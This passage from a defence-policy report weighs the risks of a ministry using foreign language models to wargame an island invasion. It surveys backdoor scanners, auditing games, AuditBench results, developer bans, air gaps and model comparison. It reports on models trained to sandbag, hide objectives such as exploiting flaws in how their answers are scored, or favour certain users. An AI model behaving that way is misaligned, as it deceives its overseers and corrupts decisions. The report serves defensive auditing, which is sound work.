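The attention term measures how strongly the rest of the prompt draws on the suspected cue. The other two terms measure how varied the model's output is and how likely its usual answer remains when the phrase is present. The three Greek letters set the weights of the terms. A low score is suspicious because a cue tends to be processed separately from the rest of the prompt and to replace the usual answer with a more predictable one. The scanner tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring phrases changes the model's behaviour.

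The method detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that had been trained to repeat a fixed phrase, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. Staff could investigate a false alarm fairly easily by trying the suspected cue on the model.

The scanner also found working cues in five of six models that wrote insecure code when cued. This test is closer to a realistic attack, but six models is a very small sample. The largest model in the whole study had 14 billion weights, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1.

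The last step of the scan is the main obstacle for a ministry. The researchers measured repeated phrases in one experiment and insecure code in the other, and they say that other behaviours would need other measures. To catch a model that plays an invader too timidly, a ministry would first have to define timidity in a way a computer could score. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on fixed responses and can't test a model available only through a hosted service. The company recommends using the scanner alongside other defences and warns that a model's files can also contain ordinary malware that runs when someone loads them, which standard security software can look for.

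Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained themselves, so the scanner's assumption may not always hold. Their method doesn't rely on that assumption. They take a public model they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts don't include the cue, the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models another 5,180 prompts and look for the ones that produce the largest differences in activations.

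This method often gives high scores to prompts on subjects close to the cue, so a tester can narrow the search without guessing the exact words. It also worked to some extent on political censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a behaviour the researchers had not planted. On a scale where 1 means that all relevant prompts came first, it scored 0.54 with one way of measuring the difference and 0.30 with another. A random order would score about 0.16. But the researchers had deliberately included some prompts close to the cues. A ministry would likewise need to include questions about island invasions, or it could miss a backdoor tied to that subject.

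Other tools look for signs that a planted behaviour is about to begin. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. In controlled tests, the probes ranked a case of imminent misbehaviour above a normal one more than 99% of the time. The staff could run such a probe during every wargame without knowing the cue that triggers the behaviour, though it might not work on a different family of models.

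Finding an internal signal also doesn't guarantee that the staff can remove the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that some features inside a model identified a known cue almost perfectly but did not control the response. When they knew the bad behaviour and the cue was a fact such as the year, Qin, Hua and colleagues could reconstruct the cue in simple test models but not in more realistic ones.

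### Auditing games

The experiments above mostly test one tool at a time, whereas in an auditing game one group hides a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it with several tools. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. The model's makers had trained it to conceal this objective. The game did not include models that had no hidden objective but were designed to look suspicious, so the teams had less need to guard against false positives.

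The UK AI Security Institute included such decoys in a harder game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that deliberately perform worse than they can. The timid invader in the island example would be an example of this if someone had planted it. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives.

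The auditors first had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that were underperforming and wrongly flagging the three that were not. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average.

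Further training was still the most useful method. A single correct example restored every underperforming model to full performance. A ministry could try this by training an open-weight model on one competent invasion and checking whether it then plays better when the island has its real name. But some of the innocent models also improved after training, and the institute's test questions had clear right answers, unlike most questions in a wargame. The experiment had only one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from an easier trial game, so it can't provide a reliable detection rate.

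Automated auditors make it possible to repeat these games many times. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 altered versions of a Llama model by combining 14 hidden behaviours with four training methods. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, sometimes with extra tools, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any of the ten was right:

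| Tools available to the automated auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus reports from another automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that supply the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

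The best tools needed no access to the weights. This seems to contradict Casper and colleagues, but the agent often used the weight-based tools poorly. In one case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on coding tests, and a tool identified features connected with programming competitions, yet the agent kept asking generic questions. A more capable auditor might have followed the clue. The last three tools also need control over how the service formats prompts, which some suppliers don't allow, so the relevant figure for a customer limited to ordinary chat is 35.5%.

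An audit's success also depends heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model. The average success rate was 51% for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest. In the hardest group, the agent succeeded less often with nine of the twelve extra tools than with ordinary chat.

One model had a hidden behaviour of giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When the agent had the model write the user's messages as well, the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. A ministry could use the same technique to look for a model that treats its officers differently from other customers.

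An automated auditor can create a new security risk if it is itself a hosted foreign model. A European ministry that used Claude to audit a Chinese model would send its test scenarios, and any weaknesses it found, to an American supplier.

### From altered models to a real foreign model

Researchers test audits on models they have altered because they can score an audit only if they know what it should find. Real models may be harder to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces, which may be absent when a behaviour develops gradually throughout training. Real models also have many harmless oddities, and auditors don't know in advance whether there is anything harmful to find.

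Some real problems might be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models were trained directly to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing. An auditor could catch a model that planned its deception in its visible reasoning. Accidental bias might also be easier to find, because nobody designed it to avoid detection. The results on altered models therefore apply most to a deliberate attacker who used similar methods, and much less to accidental bias.

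The higher a scanner's detection rate, the more a clean result should reassure the ministry. Suppose the staff thinks there is a 1% chance that its model contains a backdoor with a fixed response. If the scanner detects 88% of such backdoors and rarely raises false alarms, a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.12%. Nobody has measured the scanner's detection rate for a backdoor that makes an invader slightly too cautious. If that rate were 20%, a clean result would lower the probability only from 1% to about 0.8%.

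### Training records and the supplier's staff

With the training data, auditors can look for the documents that caused a behaviour. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues checked 11,060 transcripts and found that some of their models kept inventing replies from the user, which nobody had intended. They searched the training data and found that about 11% of the examples in one set were faulty. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66% to 0.6%. An auditor with only the weights could have found the same behaviour and wondered whether someone had planted it.

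In the island example, the records might show that censorship training had produced the weak invader. But the ministry would have to trust that the records were complete, and a supplier that had planted a backdoor would be unlikely to include the evidence. Even if the records were complete, auditors could easily miss a few hundred poisoned documents in a large training set unless they already suspected a particular phrase.

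The supplier's staff can explain the records and show how the service works. To check for disclosure, an auditor could find out which employees can open stored prompts and compare the access log with the supplier's account. To test Palantir's claim that NATO's Maven has no kill switch, an engineer could disconnect a copy from the supplier and see what still worked. This test would not rule out a kill switch being added in a later update.

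Casper and colleagues describe a way to test a model without handing over its weights. The auditors write their tests on a mock version, and the supplier runs them on the real one. This protects the supplier's secrets better than the ministry's, since the supplier sees every test. To keep its plans secret, the ministry would have to replace the real island in its test scenarios with an invented one, and would then miss any behaviour tied to the real name.

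### Inspection by someone else

A ministry that can't get deeper access may be able to rely on an inspector who has it, such as a national institute or an outside evaluator embedded in the supplier's offices. Casper and colleagues favour secure rooms where auditors can study a model without taking a copy. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites.

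The UK AI Security Institute is the closest to such an inspector for American models. Its work on Fable 5's safeguards shows that it can examine a foreign company's model before ordinary customers have it. But testing safeguards against misuse does not establish whether the model plays an invader convincingly. Fable 5 also changed after its suspension, so a report on the version tested before launch would not fully describe the later one. To interpret any such report, a buyer needs to know which version the inspector tested, what access it had, and what the supplier refused to show.

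The institute is part of the British government, and its first duty is to Britain. If it found a weakness in an American model, it might tell the supplier and the US government long before it told another country's defence ministry. It might also withhold a finding that would embarrass an ally or help an attacker. A government might even keep quiet about a backdoor in a model its rivals use so that its own intelligence service could exploit it.

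The inspector also needs the supplier's goodwill. Casper and colleagues argue that, without legal requirements, developers have strong reasons to limit auditors' access. An institute that published a harsh report might get less time with the next model. US financial law addresses a similar problem by requiring company auditors to avoid conflicts of interest, and regulators enforce the rules. In AI research, people also move between developers and auditors. The institute's auditing game had a co-author from Anthropic, who brought useful expertise but whose employer sells the kind of model that such audits examine.

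A ministry could ask to embed its own evaluator, who would at least know what the model was for. However, an order like the US directive of June 2026 would bar a visiting foreign officer and end both the inspection and the service.

Reports from inspectors with opposing interests would be more informative than several from the same alliance. An American institute has a reason to publicise flaws in Chinese models, so its finding that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack the institute tried is more convincing than the same claim from the model's developer. A buyer considering an American model would likewise want a favourable report from an institute that had no wish to see that model succeed.

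## Security measures when the model cannot be inspected

A ministry that has no one it trusts to inspect a model can still control which models it buys, where they run, what its staff tell them and how far commanders rely on the answers. Most of these measures help mainly against one or two of the four exposures, so a ministry needs a combination.

### Banning a developer

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, available in AGORA, gave the US defence secretary 30 days to order the removal of AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer, from the department's systems. It also bars contractors from using this AI in their work for the department.

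The act is much less strict with other Chinese developers. It only requires the secretary to consider excluding models from companies that are based in countries such as China or appear on certain US government lists. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* both describe a wider ban, but the text creates one only if the secretary issues guidance. The secretary can waive the ban for testing or operational military activities, so an American staff that wanted a DeepSeek model to play a Chinese invader could ask for a waiver.

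Congress had not finished the successor act for fiscal 2027 by mid-October 2026, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed version with a Senate committee's. A procedural vote to bring the bill to the Senate floor had failed 50–46 in July, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*.

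Separate orders under a 2018 supply chain law exclude DeepSeek from federal civilian, military and intelligence agencies. New York, Tennessee and Virginia had already restricted its use by state employees. The Department of Homeland Security issued the civilian order, and IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that it also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the military and intelligence orders define the excluded products differently and that the civilian order is broader. The ban may therefore be less clear for a military planning tool that an American contractor built on DeepSeek's weights than for a civilian agency's chatbot built on them.

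Most of DHS's published reasons concern DeepSeek's own service and app, such as its use of servers in China and the risk that prompts could reach the Chinese government. Those reasons don't apply to a copy of the weights on an isolated government computer. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to other Chinese models and to American ones. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities. Those would matter on an isolated computer, but they are a reason to examine every developer's files. A ban by name has the advantage that officials can enforce it without assessing each model.

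Enforcement still depends on finding the banned model. According to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), civilian contractors must make reasonable inquiries, including among subcontractors, and report any DeepSeek product within three business days of identifying it. But they can report only the models they know about. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the American company Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on Kimi K2.5 from China's Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the base model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

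The two House committees that investigated Cursor want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The Trump administration was considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, without new restrictions on using them (Reuters, *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*). Either measure would help buyers if the vendor is honest, but a dishonest vendor could leave a model off the list. A list of models also might not show that one of them was trained on answers from another developer's model.

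Banning a developer removes all four exposures to that developer, provided the ban also keeps out models derived from its own, but it can increase dependence on the remaining developers. A European ministry that excluded Chinese open-weight models might use more American hosted ones. The committees' chairmen concede that American developers had not yet matched the price, performance and flexibility of the Chinese models. Removal can also be slow. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months.

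### Air gaps, state-run servers and confidential computing

To run an open-weight model behind an air gap, staff download it on an ordinary computer, scan the files for malware and carry them on a disk to the isolated machines. The supplier then can't receive prompts or switch the model off, but any planted behaviour or bias remains in the weights.

The House committees, which would prefer that nobody used Chinese models, said that running them in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, even on the ordinary servers that companies such as Airbnb use. The committees also found a Chinese military project that called for running models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet, which suggests that China's armed forces want an air gap even for domestic models.

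The cost of hardware for an air-gapped model depends on the model's size. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights occupy 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so a ministry would need nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory just to hold them. Compressing the weights to half a byte each reduces that to five chips but produces a slightly different model, which needs its own tests. Staff also have to carry new maps and intelligence reports across the air gap on disks, and any disk could let malware in or a plan out. Nor does an air gap stop an officer from photographing the screen. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, based partly on interviews and a workshop, concludes that people are the most vulnerable element of military AI.

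Ukraine has chosen a looser form of containment. Danylo Tsvok, chief AI officer at its digital ministry, told the broadcaster 24 Канал that the state uses foreign technology but runs it on servers it controls. In Diia.AI, the government's assistant for public services, Google's open-weight Gemma model receives only anonymised information. Tsvok said this did not reduce quality, and that his ministry's teams attack and defend each product to find weaknesses. 24 Канал's *Як Україна готується до відключення ШІ в оборонці* reports that the ministry also sees a need for national certification and audits of models used by state bodies.

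Tsvok included defence among the critical systems that should keep working whatever a foreign supplier does, but his detailed example is a civilian service. Anonymising a war plan is harder than removing a citizen's name from a question about a permit, because a question about defending an island loses much of its meaning without the distances, beaches and forces.

A supplier's engineers can still see material on a state-run server if they maintain it. Requiring these engineers to be cleared citizens of the customer's own country, as Palantir says it does, reduces this risk, and Germany's rule against giving industry staff access to national datasets goes further. Such restrictions slow repairs and limit the choice of engineers. Clearance doesn't help if the engineers have to send fault reports containing prompts to a foreign head office.

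If the best model is available only as a hosted service, confidential computing offers some protection. The processor encrypts the memory a program uses and keeps the key inside the chip, so administrators of the cloud service can't simply read that memory. The ministry's computer can also check the hardware's signed record of the software it has loaded, and send a prompt only if that software is an approved version.

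Confidential computing makes disclosure harder but doesn't rule it out. Researchers have repeatedly broken its protections. Some attacks infer secrets from timing or patterns of memory use, and others require physical access to the machine, which the cloud company has. Someone must also verify that the approved software doesn't copy prompts elsewhere, and the ministry must trust the chip's maker, which may be subject to the same government as the model's supplier. Confidential computing also leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the supplier can still turn off the machine.

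### Provenance, frozen versions and JSP 936

A ministry can check that the model it runs is the one it tested by comparing cryptographic fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short number computed from an entire file, and changing even one weight gives a different fingerprint. The developer signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and the ministry uses the matching public key to confirm that the file came from the developer and that nobody has altered it since the developer signed it.

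Signing a model costs almost nothing and blocks a realistic attack, in which someone posts a doctored copy of a popular model on a download site. Altering a released model need not be expensive. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee say that stripping the safeguards from one recent Chinese open-weight model takes only a few thousand dollars of computing. A valid signature does not protect against a developer who planted malicious behaviour before signing.

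Fine-tuning and compression produce new files, which the developer's signature does not cover. The contractor or ministry that makes each change has to sign the result and record the data and software used. Together these signatures form the core of a provenance record and would help the ministry trace a fault to the stage at which it appeared, provided it kept the earlier versions to test.

Freezing a version means refusing updates until staff have tested them. This prevents the model from changing partway through the 300 island games, but it also leaves in place any flaw found later. A sensible compromise is to freeze the model for the length of a study and decide about updates afterwards. With a hosted model, the ministry needs the supplier to agree to the freeze and a way to check that it complies.

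The acceptance test should use the same compressed weights, standing instructions, doctrine documents and temperature setting that the planners will use. Some backdoors appear only after compression, and a few added sentences can change how aggressively a model plays. This kind of testing works well for finding unplanned bias on the questions tested, but it is unlikely to detect a backdoor if nobody tries the cue that triggers it.

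Britain's main rules on the subject are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. The directive explicitly covers tools that help develop courses of action. It warns that believable but wrong output from a language model may lead operators into poor decisions, and it requires documents produced with AI to state that fact. When an AI system gives advice, staff should also identify other sources of information and their origins, so they can judge how much the AI influences the decision.

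JSP 936 uses "must" for obligations and "should" for good practice, and its rule about alternative sources is a "should". The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point". The directive has nonetheless changed how the ministry is organised. Each of the ministry's component organisations has appointed a senior officer responsible for AI, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

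Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in defence* says that suppliers must provide assurance about their products, including where the data came from. In an article on guidance for industry, the law firm adds that buyers need a record of the whole system's risks and surroundings as well as documents about the model (Burges Salmon). A ministry buying a planning platform with an unnamed language model inside would need both.

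JSP 936 calls for monitoring "at an appropriate rate" and renewed assurance whenever a model changes, but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that neither requirement yet translates into concrete contract terms. A supplier could therefore update a model without being contractually required to give notice in time for a new test.

The United States is trying to put such requirements into contracts. Freshfields reports that Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI that covers data poisoning, tampering, theft and continuous monitoring. According to Lawfare, the standards will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. An ally that buys the same products might benefit, but the framework is meant to reduce risks to the US military, which don't include an American supplier reading an ally's plans under American law.

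### Disguising the scenario

A ministry that has to use a hosted model can disguise the question. In the island example, staff could invent a name for the island, redraw the coastline and multiply the forces on both sides by a secret factor. With a factor of 0.7, the defender's 200 missiles become 140 and the invader's 60 landing ships become 42. Staff then run the game with the false numbers and convert the results back.

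An observer who knows that the real invader has 60 landing ships can divide the game's figure of 42 by 60 to find the scaling factor, then work out that the ministry has 200 missiles. Using a different factor for each number would prevent this, but it would also distort the balance of forces, so the game would test a different plan. Some battles also don't scale neatly, because a game can't include 0.7 of a submarine. Disguise works best for questions that need few exact numbers, such as how an invader might use deception.

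An invented name also avoids any planted behaviour or political training tied to the real name, and it may reduce bias for or against a particular country. A model could still recognise the country from a distinctive coastline or mix of forces, and the disguise does little to hide a pattern such as thirty consecutive games about warning time.

### Comparing models of different origin

Comparing two models follows the same logic as JSP 936's advice to identify alternative sources. Staff give both models the same question and investigate when the answers differ. How much protection this provides depends on how often the models make mistakes together:

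P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong).

Suppose two models are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. But if the second model is also wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% of cases, twelve times as many. The 60% is an assumption chosen to show the effect.

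| Result | Independent errors | 60% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.25% | 93% |
| Only one wrong | 9.5% | 4% |
| Both wrong | 0.25% | 3% |

The pair with shared errors disagrees less, so it would look more reliable to a staff that treated agreement as confirmation. To tell which kind of pair it has, the staff could ask both models 400 questions with known answers, taken from old exercises. Each model should get about 20 wrong. Both would miss the same question about once if their errors were independent and about 12 times if 60% of their errors overlapped, so even this small test would show the difference. Most questions about the invader's moves have no known right answer, and the models' errors might overlap by a different amount there.

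Models from different countries can share errors because their developers gather much of the same text from the web, and some models may have been trained on one another's answers. Two models are more useful as checks on each other when they have less training data and ancestry in common. A French product built on a Chinese model, for example, would be a poor check on that model.

The method is better suited to finding a backdoor that one supplier has planted, because an unrelated model is unlikely to react to the same cue. The games must contain the cue, though, so some should use the island's real name. If the second model is also hosted, the comparison sends the plans to another supplier. Britain's Defence AI Centre is developing a "Model Arena" that, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*, might spare individual staffs some of the work.

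### Conventional simulation and human red teams

Staff can also check the most important results by re-running the games without a language model. They can replace the model that plays the invader with written rules, such as "land at the least defended beach within range", which officers can read and change. This is more useful than repeating the same moves in the ministry's own simulation, which already calculates the combat in the island games. Writing the rules takes time, and a rule-based invader is predictable, but it can't have picked up a bias from a foreign developer's training data.

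A human red team, a group of officers who play the enemy, is less predictable, but the staff can't play hundreds of games this way, which limits what it can learn. Suppose the garrison holds in 80% of the games against the model but in only four of ten against officers. That difference is hard to dismiss, because if the true chance of holding were 80%, the garrison would hold in four or fewer games out of ten only about 0.6% of the time. It would hold in six or fewer about 12% of the time, so a result of six would be much weaker evidence. Ten games can therefore show that the model's invader is badly wrong, but could easily miss that it is somewhat too timid.

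Officers get more from their time if they start from the decisive turn of a recorded game instead of replaying the whole campaign. They can take over the invader's position just before the landing, without seeing what the model did, and then compare their choice with the model's. The officers may share the blind spots of the colleagues who wrote the plans, so at least some should come from outside the planning staff.

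### Replaceable models, exit drills and contracts

Wei and Shu propose making the foreign model in a military AI system replaceable by putting state-owned software between the staff and the models they use. This software converts every model's answers to a common format, records which version produced them and selects a fallback when a model is unavailable. It also contains the rules about who approves what, so another model can take over without a redesign. Tsvok describes a similar aim in Ukraine, where the ministry builds its systems so that it can quickly replace one AI technology with another.

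Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. They don't report testing their design. DoorDash's six-month estimate for its embedded model gives some idea of what a buyer faces without such a design, though it concerns a delivery company. A standard format also can't make the old and new models' results comparable.

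An exit drill tests whether the fallback works. The staff loses access to the main model for two days without warning and must finish a planning task with the substitute or by hand. They record the delay, the missing data and any tasks that nobody remembers how to do. Two drills a year would take four working days, less than 2% of the staff's time. The Atlantic Council recommends that NATO maintain rehearsed secondary systems for passing information, and warns that people may lose skills as they delegate more tasks to machines.

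Contracts can prevent some disputes with the supplier. For planning work, the most valuable rights are probably to keep a frozen version of the model, to continue running it after the contract ends, to receive notice of changes and to hold copies of all prompts and game records. Defence Online (2025) recommends that buyers also ask for disaster recovery plans, access to logs and the right to call regular audits. Hogan Lovells warns that procurement rules often limit changes to a contract after its award, so a ministry should ask for these rights before it signs.

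Contractual remedies can be slow. The Pentagon's guidance on "unbiased" AI gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a model's output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The ministry needs less time than that to play all 300 island games. The guidance usefully lets officials ask about training and safeguards, but it also applies the Trump administration's idea of neutrality, which an ally may not share. And no contract would have kept a foreign customer connected in June 2026, when a government order overrode the supplier's wishes.

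### Domestic development and its price

Some governments want to depend less on foreign suppliers. Ukraine is developing a national language model and its own computing centre. France designated the military use of AI an "essential security interest" on 19 June 2026. Erkul Dayanç (2026) reports that Defence Minister Catherine Vautrin said this put AI on the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography. Her ministry must now keep control over its technological dependencies, from the design of algorithms to their use in operations.

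The designation's most concrete effect is to allow exceptional purchasing procedures under European law, which Vautrin said could cut timelines from months to weeks when necessary. That would help France replace a foreign supplier that withdrew, as long as a suitable, trusted replacement existed. The policy defines military AI as AI in systems capable of using or suppressing force. A command system that directs weapons would seem to qualify, but a program that only plays wargames might not.

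A domestic model keeps plans away from foreign suppliers and is much harder to shut off from abroad, although its chips may still be foreign-made. It protects less well against planted behaviour and bias. Its developers may train it on poisoned documents from the web or build it from a foreign base model, and they may share their own government's assumptions about the enemy.

The case against full independence is that a safer model may give worse advice. Suppose a foreign model misjudges the invader's best move 5% of the time, a domestic one does so 10% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that the foreign model contains sabotage that makes it wrong every time. The foreign model's expected error rate is

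0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 6%,

which is still well below 10%. By avoiding a small risk of sabotage, the ministry would accept more ordinary mistakes. Wei and Shu also think it may be unrealistic to eliminate commercial dependence, and Tsvok says Ukraine uses foreign technology partly to keep up the pace of innovation.

The calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful. A saboteur would save the bad advice for the decision that mattered most, so a 1% chance of sabotage might deserve far more weight than it gets in the average. The domestic model's disadvantage also depends on the task. It may be small for narrow tasks with good data, such as predicting unit movements, which Huang and colleagues' small model did. It is probably larger when a model has to invent strategies for an unfamiliar war.

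### Measures against the four exposures

The entries below are judgements based on how each measure works. Few of these measures have been through a trial in real planning.

| Measure | Disclosure | Planted behaviour | Unplanned bias | Loss of access | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a developer | Removed for that developer | Removed, unless a derivative gets through | Removed, unless a derivative gets through | Ends one dependence, may deepen others | Fewer capable models |
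| Air gap | Strong protection from the supplier | None | None | Strong against remote shut-off; updates may end | Hardware and manual transfers |
| State-run servers, cleared staff | Partial | None | None | Partial | Slower repairs |
| Confidential computing | Partial | None | None | None | Trust in the chip's maker |
| Signed and frozen versions | None | Stops later tampering | Keeps it constant | Helps if the ministry holds the weights | Older model |
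| Tests of the deployed form | None | Weak if the cue is unknown | Good for the questions tested | None | Staff time |
| Disguised scenarios | Partial | Avoids cues tied to real names | Partial | None | Less realism |
| Second, unrelated model | Worse if it is also hosted | Good for one supplier's backdoor | Good where errors differ | Provides a fallback | More games to run |
| Rule-based invader, human red team | None | Good for large effects | Good for large effects | Keeps skills alive | Officers' time |
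| Replaceable models, exit drills | None | Faster replacement of a suspect model | Faster replacement | Strong | Engineering and drills |
| Contract rights | Partial | Partial | Partial | Useful against a supplier, not a government order | Bargaining power |
| Domestic development | Strong against foreign suppliers | Partial | Partial | Strong | Money and often capability |

### A proportionate set for the island

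The ministry doesn't need every measure in the table to compare three defence plans. If it finds an open-weight model that plays the invader nearly as well as the best hosted one, it can run that model on an air-gapped system, check the developer's signature and freeze the version for the length of the study. This removes most of the risk that the supplier will learn about the plans or shut the model off remotely, and it makes confidential computing unnecessary. Building a new domestic model would take far too long for one decision.

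The remaining effort goes into the two exposures that an air gap leaves untouched. The staff plays 100 games per plan under an invented name, then has an unrelated model from another country play 20 more of each. At 20 games a day, the extra 60 games take three days. Suppose these are the results:

| Plan | Main model: island held | Second model: island held |
|---|---|---|
| Garrison | 78 of 100 | 10 of 20 |
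| Counter-landing | 61 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| Sea denial | 70 of 100 | 14 of 20 |

The models nearly agree about two of the plans, but the garrison's success rate drops from 78% to 50%. The standard error of that gap is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 100 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 20) ≈ 0.119, or 12 points.

A gap of 28 points would occur by chance about 2% of the time for a single plan, and about 6% of the time for at least one of the three. This evidence is too weak to accuse anyone of sabotage but strong enough to justify ten garrison games against a human red team. If the officers play two games a day, the whole study takes 23 days: 15 for the main model, three for the second and five for the red team. If the officers also take the island in about half their games, the commander should not choose the garrison plan based on the first hundred games.

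In a crisis the ministry might not have 23 days for the full comparison. It could do the comparison in peacetime, keep both models installed, and re-run only the leading plan with current information when a crisis begins. That would take five days for 100 games. An exit drill would show whether the staff could manage the re-run with the second model alone.

If no open-weight model is good enough, the ministry has to accept more risk of disclosure. It could use the hosted model to invent invader strategies for a disguised island, then test them on its own computers with the real figures for missile stocks and warning times, which it would not send to the provider. It would keep the open-weight model installed as a fallback, even though that model plays the invader less well, in case the hosted one becomes unavailable.
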